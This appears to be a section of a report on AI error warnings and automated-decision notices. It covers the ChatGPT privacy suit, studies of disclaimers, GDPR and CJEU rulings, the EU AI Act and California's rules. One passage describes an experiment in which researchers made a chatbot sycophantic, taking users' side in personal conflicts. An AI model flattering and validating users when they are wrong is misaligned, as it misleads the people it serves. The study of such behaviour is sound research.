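OpenAI has used its privacy policy as a defence in court, in a case about alleged disclosures to other companies, not training. Amargo Couture, a ChatGPT user in San Diego, filed the proposed class action in California on 13 May 2026. She alleged that tracking code on ChatGPT's website sent users' questions to Meta and Google without the users' knowledge or consent, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026).

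In July OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Couture had consented by accepting its privacy policy, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Privacy Suit* (2026). Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026) reports that the company cited its disclosure to users that it shared prompts with vendors and service providers.

Couture amended her complaint before Judge Marilyn Huff had ruled. In August OpenAI asked for dismissal again, arguing that its policies made no exception for questions about health or budgeting, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (2026). At that point, the judge had not yet decided whether accepting the policy amounted to consent.

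Other companies have had mixed results with similar arguments. In a privacy case against xAI, a judge ruled that the sign-up and chat screens of its chatbot, Grok, didn't make the terms reasonably conspicuous, so the company couldn't use a clause in them to move the case to Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. But Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that another judge, in a case over voice data, found that a user had allowed Meta to use his personal data when he signed up for Facebook.

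According to Law360's summaries, neither ruling depended on whether the user had understood the terms. That gives companies a reason to make their terms conspicuous and keep a record of the click, but much less reason to test whether users understand them. If Huff accepts OpenAI's argument, the sentence about vendors and service providers could count against people who never opened the policy, as well as people who read that sentence carefully and still didn't guess that it might cover Meta and Google.

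## Warnings about AI errors and notices of automated decisions

Most notices about AI errors and automated decisions don't ask for consent, so their aims differ from those of a sign-up screen. An error warning succeeds if people rely on the AI less when it is wrong but don't ignore it when it is right. A notice about an automated decision succeeds if the person affected can spot a mistake and contest it.

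### Where companies put error warnings

The seven-word notice under ChatGPT's chat box is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." AI companies give more detail on help pages, for example that a model can invent a source or describe an old law as current. The most detail is in system cards, which are reports companies publish with new models on how they tested them and what problems they found. A system card can run to more than 100 pages. At an assumed 400 words a page, 100 pages would take nearly three hours to read at the average speed Brysbaert estimated.

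These three texts work roughly like the layers of a notice, but someone who read all three still wouldn't know whether a particular answer was wrong. A system card may report how often a model got test questions wrong. That error rate is more useful to a hospital choosing between models than to a patient with one answer about a drug dose.

Google has used a collapsed error warning for its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, a reprint of a Guardian report from February 2026, people who searched for medical advice first saw a summary with no disclaimer. They had to click "Show more" to find one at the end of the longer text, in a smaller, lighter font. Google didn't deny this, but said the summaries themselves often tell people to seek medical attention.

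Assuming that one reader in five clicks the button and half of those reach the end, 90% of readers would never see the disclaimer. This group would include everyone who was satisfied with the short answer, and they may need the warning most. Sonali Sharma, a Stanford researcher quoted in the report, similarly said that a summary that looks complete discourages people from reading on.

A warning can also come too early. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) describes a university chatbot that displayed its warning only on the login page, before students had seen any answers, and contrasts this with a warning that stays on screen during the chat.

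### Do fixed warnings change what people do?

A warning might lead someone to doubt an answer but not check it, or to check it but miss the error. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between scepticism, verification and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). Of the 18 studies they reviewed, they classified only two as examining scepticism, six as examining verification and all 18 as examining reliance. They concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they compared.

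Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the wording of ChatGPT's own warning on 186 medical students. The students read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then saw advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, explaining why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. A randomly chosen group also saw the warning. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

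The paper's title overstates what this experiment can show. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved or doubled the odds of following the advice. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who followed the advice wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The students also gave the advice only about half the weight that people gave advisers in earlier studies, so there was little excessive trust for a warning to reduce.

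In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 Americans to answer two difficult logic questions from the law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. After each answer, people saw advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly made good or bad, and could answer again. One group saw a fixed disclaimer under the advice, reminding them to verify it. Another saw red or pink highlighting on the words the model was least certain about. A third got reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it.

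These are the results for the logic questions, leaving out cases where the person's first answer already matched the advice:

| What people saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, measured as the percentage of correct advice they followed divided by the percentage of wrong advice they followed. That ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = .04). Highlighting made people follow less of the wrong advice, but they seemed to follow less of the correct advice too.

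Blanchard and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The disclaimer's result on the logic questions is hard to reconcile with that claim, but the result is fragile. The researchers made 12 such comparisons, so one at p = .04 could easily be due to chance. None of the three designs improved the ratio for the bean jars, and the disclaimer didn't significantly raise the number of logic questions people got right.

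A much larger experiment tested a banner that stayed on screen throughout a conversation. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take the user's side. Sycophancy is this tendency to flatter and agree. One group saw no banner, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human". A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw the same warning with an added statement that this can harm relationships and wellbeing.

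The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings didn't significantly change how right people thought they had been, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people see the AI and how much it influences them, but the gap may be smaller than that suggests. The warning about harm lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's belief that they were right by 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, though only the first was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter, and their confidence intervals for the two sycophancy warnings' effects on people's belief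 that they were right don't rule out one that large. The experiment does show that any benefit was small, even with a specific warning in view for the entire conversation.

It also concerned flattery, not false statements. Flattery is harder to check than a fact such as a drug dose, because a person can't easily look up whether they were unfair to their sister. The researchers only raise the possibility that warnings about factual errors are similarly limited.

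Warnings may have weak effects partly because people already know that chatbots make mistakes. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations, the false but plausible statements that language models produce. More than half of those who had experienced them said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. That works for a clumsy answer but not for a wrong number in a fluent one, and a warning that the chatbot makes mistakes wouldn't help these people find the number.

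### Warnings tied to a particular answer

A warning can point to the claim that needs checking. *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) reports a pilot study that compared this kind of warning with a fixed one. Eighteen people answered 18 questions about American history with help from a chatbot. Its responses were correct for six questions, subtly wrong or biased for six, and plainly wrong for six. One group saw no warning, one saw ChatGPT's standard warning, and one saw a message describing the problem with that particular response.

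| Warning | Score when the AI was correct | Subtly wrong | Plainly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard line | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Specific to the answer | 100% | 89% | 81% |

The percentages fit groups of six people, so each figure rests on about 36 answers, and one careful participant could shift it noticeably. Every group also did worse on the obvious errors than on the subtle ones, which is odd. The ranking of the groups is encouraging for specific warnings, but the standard warning did better here than in most other studies, which is another reason for caution.

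The comparison is also biased towards the specific warning, because the researchers wrote the errors and so knew where they were. A company's software would miss some errors and flag some correct statements. One participant asked, "Why can't you just provide us the right answer". If the software can explain an error, the company should usually correct it before anyone sees it. Specific warnings make most sense where the software can detect that a claim is doubtful but can't determine the truth. Bo and colleagues tested highlighting of this kind, which made people more hesitant but not clearly better at judging the advice.

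Another approach is to make checking easier. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar randomly varied how conversational a health chatbot was and whether people could check its response. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, 477 people each sent the chatbot one question and got a false answer, such as a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could choose to click it, and the rest had neither the icon nor the button.

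Trust fell only among people who clicked a button; the icon alone didn't reduce it. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to click did so. That is far higher than the share of people who open a privacy policy when signing up, although these participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. The people who chose to check may have been more doubtful from the start, so the results from those who had to click are better evidence that checking itself lowers trust. Every answer was false, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would keep trusting a correct one.

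Similarly, in *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing web search results next to an AI's answer helped people detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the system. A company may be reluctant to add a feature that makes its product look worse, even if it helps users make better decisions.

Targeted information can be given before an AI system produces an answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three tasks. A company could take such descriptions from its system card and show them on the screen where they apply. For example, a law student who read the short warning "This assistant often gets dates of court rulings wrong" would know to check those dates.

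No warning covers every kind of failure. Blanchard and colleagues summarise a study in which 1,298 people tried to diagnose a described medical case. Some used older language models, and a control group used their usual sources. By themselves, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Part of the problem lay in the conversation between the person and the model, so doubting the AI's answer wouldn't have been enough. For example, a patient who forgets to mention a symptom also needs the chatbot to ask about it.

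Blanchard and colleagues conclude that disclosing the possibility of error also gives organisations limited protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though another page of its website had the correct information. For layered notices, this means that accurate text on another page doesn't necessarily make up for a false statement the customer saw first.

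### What the GDPR requires about automated decisions

The GDPR requires companies to tell people when they make automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22. They must also give meaningful information about the logic involved and explain the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, such as from a credit reference agency. Article 15 lets people request the same information later, including after a decision.

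Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

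A credit agency calculates a customer's score, and a bank or phone company then accepts or refuses the customer. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank or phone company "draws strongly" on it, according to a summary published by Mondaq. An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just because another company sends the refusal.

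These duties apply at different times. A person applying for a phone contract gets the Article 13 notice with everything else on the application form, when their main concern is getting the phone. If they are refused, they want to know why, and they can't learn that from general information about scoring.

### What the court said about a refused phone contract

Case C-203/22 began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that CK's credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her, and she complained to the Austrian data protection authority. A court in Vienna eventually asked the CJEU what Dun & Bradstreet had to explain.

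On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) that people can ask for the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into a particular result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. People must also be able to understand which of their data the company used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The explanation must enable them to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

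The court said that sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the process isn't enough to meet this duty, because most people couldn't follow either. It suggested that a company could instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different data.

Suppose a phone company requires a score of 600. All the numbers in this example are invented. The agency starts every customer at 640, takes off 45 points for each missed payment and adds 20 for living at the same address for five years. A customer with two missed payments and a stable address scores:

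640 − (2 × 45) + 20 = 570

The company could write, "We refused your application after an automated credit check that considered your payment history, your address and other factors." This lists some of the data but not how they affected the score, so the customer can't tell what to dispute. Printing the scoring formula would help her even less, because it might have hundreds of terms.

A more useful explanation would be: "You scored 570, and we require 600. The main reason was two missed payments, in March and June 2024. With only one missed payment, you would have scored 615 and we would have accepted you." A customer who had paid her June bill on time would then know that the June record is wrong, that correcting it would reverse the decision, and that she should look for the receipt.

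A weakness of this method is that several changes could often lead to a different result, and the company chooses which to mention. It might tell a customer that a higher income would have helped when correcting an old address would have been easier. An explanation based only on changes can also hide an unfair rule. If the score penalised everyone in a certain postcode, a customer might learn that moving house would help but not that the company was treating her whole neighbourhood as a risk. Customers need to see the data and the principle behind the decision as well as the suggested change.

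*The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, similarly holds that a person must know how the system works and why it reached its decision in order to contest it. It also notes that the required level of information is the same whether or not the decision was favourable. A customer who gets the contract has the same right to an explanation, though they may not ask for one.

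According to MLex, the court said that if a company objects that a full explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, rather than the company, then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

The judgment concerns the content of an explanation and doesn't address whether part of it can be collapsed under a heading, but it does suggest how a company might divide one. Customers would need to see the result, the data that decided it and how to contest it in order to act on them. The company could collapse a general account of how the agency builds its scores. An explanation that starts with three screens about statistical methods would probably not count as concise, even if it were accurate.

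### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend partly on how risky an AI system is. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is doing so. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

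Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right can apply when a human made the final decision with the AI's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so CK would still rely mainly on the GDPR.

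Article 50 covers ordinary chatbots too. Their developers must make sure people are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. A company therefore can't disclose this only in collapsed text. But the article doesn't require a warning that the AI makes mistakes. The banner "This chatbot is AI, not human", which had no effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, is close to what Article 50 requires. The law hasn't failed if it aims to prevent deception, but lawmakers shouldn't expect such a label to make people more careful.

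The duty to identify chatbots has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act originally set the same date for Articles 26 and 86, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. For uses such as credit scoring, the proposal would delay them until December 2027 at the latest. Whether a refused customer can already use Article 86 depends on that postponement.

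### California's rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency opened its draft rules on automated decisionmaking technology for comment on 22 November 2024, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), and the final rules were approved in September 2025. They took effect on 1 January 2026, with some requirements starting later, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. Companies that already use the technology for significant decisions, in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions.

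A company must notify people before it uses automated decision-making technology on them. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, people can also ask how the technology worked in their case, including its logic and output. They can opt out through a link called "Opt-Out of Automated Decision-Making Technology", with some exceptions. For example, a company may not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

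The rules apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that they exclude decisions with real human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider it alongside other information and have the authority to change the decision. A lender that employs such reviewers doesn't owe customers this notice, even if the reviewers nearly always agree with the software. Under the *SCHUFA* judgment, the outcome depends instead on how heavily the company relied on the score.

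The November 2024 draft let companies put the explanation of how the technology works in a layered notice or behind a link. The agency revised the rules before approving them, so a company that wants to use this option should check the final wording of section 7220, which governs the notice. Whatever the final wording, a link would suit the technical explanation better than the facts a person needs to notice that a decision is coming, such as its purpose and the right to opt out.

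### Feeling informed and being able to object

An explanation can satisfy people without helping them. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made an AI's answers seem better and led people to ask fewer follow-up questions, but also made them rely more on wrong answers. Links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier.

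Asking people how much a notice influenced them doesn't work either. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages of financial, medical and AI-related information, with a disclaimer in different places or no disclaimer. People rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.40 out of 5 when it was in bold at the end, and at 3.12 when there wasn't one. The differences between placements weren't significant. If people report being moderately influenced by a disclaimer they never saw, their ratings can't show that a real one worked.

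A credit refusal allows a better test. Researchers could give people the letter and ask which record lowered the score most, whether correcting it would change the result and what evidence they would send. Someone who had understood the invented letter above would name the June payment, say that removing it would bring the score to 615 and offer a receipt as evidence. Some participants should get a letter with no explanation, as in Ebert and colleagues' control group, because many people would guess without one that missed payments harm a credit score. The test should also include correct decisions, to check whether the notice helps people recognise mistakes or just leads everyone to appeal.

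None of the experiments on warnings and explanations in this section compared a layered version with the same text fully visible. They can show whether a visible warning changes behaviour, but not whether collapsing the details of a credit decision helps or harms the person who receives it.

### Which earlier findings apply

Studies of people signing up for services don't reliably show how people read a refusal notice. Hardly any software shoppers opened a licence agreement, but they had no reason to think anything was wrong. Someone who has just been refused a loan is more like the participants in an open-book test, who opened the text because they had a question to answer. Collapsing the background information is therefore less risky after a refusal than at sign-up.

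That applies only if people know a decision has gone against them. A borrower offered 9% interest may not realise a different score would have brought the rate down to 6%, and a job applicant who hears nothing may never learn that software rejected the application. These people have as much at stake as CK but nothing to prompt them to look. People who are shown a notice before a decision also have no such prompt, so the low opening rates at sign-up are still relevant to those notices.

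Even motivated readers can stop reading too soon. McDonald and colleagues gave people specific questions, and many still seem to have answered from the short layer alone. A refusal that begins "You did not meet our lending criteria" could have the same effect, because it sounds like a complete answer. The education gap in the KidsZone quiz probably applies to refusal notices too. A refused applicant may read every word and still not understand how a credit score works.

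Memory matters much less for a decision notice, since the person can keep the letter open while writing an appeal. An error warning has to be remembered when someone is about to act on a false answer. People are also much more likely to stop noticing error warnings than notices such as credit refusals, which most people rarely receive. Participants in the experiment by Bo and colleagues saw the disclaimer only four times, whereas a regular ChatGPT user may have had it on screen for thousands of answers.

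The advice to put surprising facts in the first layer applies to both AI error warnings and notices of automated decisions. People learned most from Ebert and colleagues' short notice when it described practices they hadn't expected. Most chatbot users already expect mistakes, which is a reason against putting the usual error warning in the first layer. A bank's chatbot could instead say, "I can't see payments made today", which a customer checking whether the rent has gone out might not know.

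In the phone contract experiment, the summary table helped people with the terms it covered but seemed to draw attention away from the others. A summary in a decision notice could have the same effect. A customer who reads that missed payments were the main reason for a refusal might overlook a wrong address further down. Since the notice concerns only one person, the company can often list all the decisive records without collapsing any, and put a link for disputing each record next to it.
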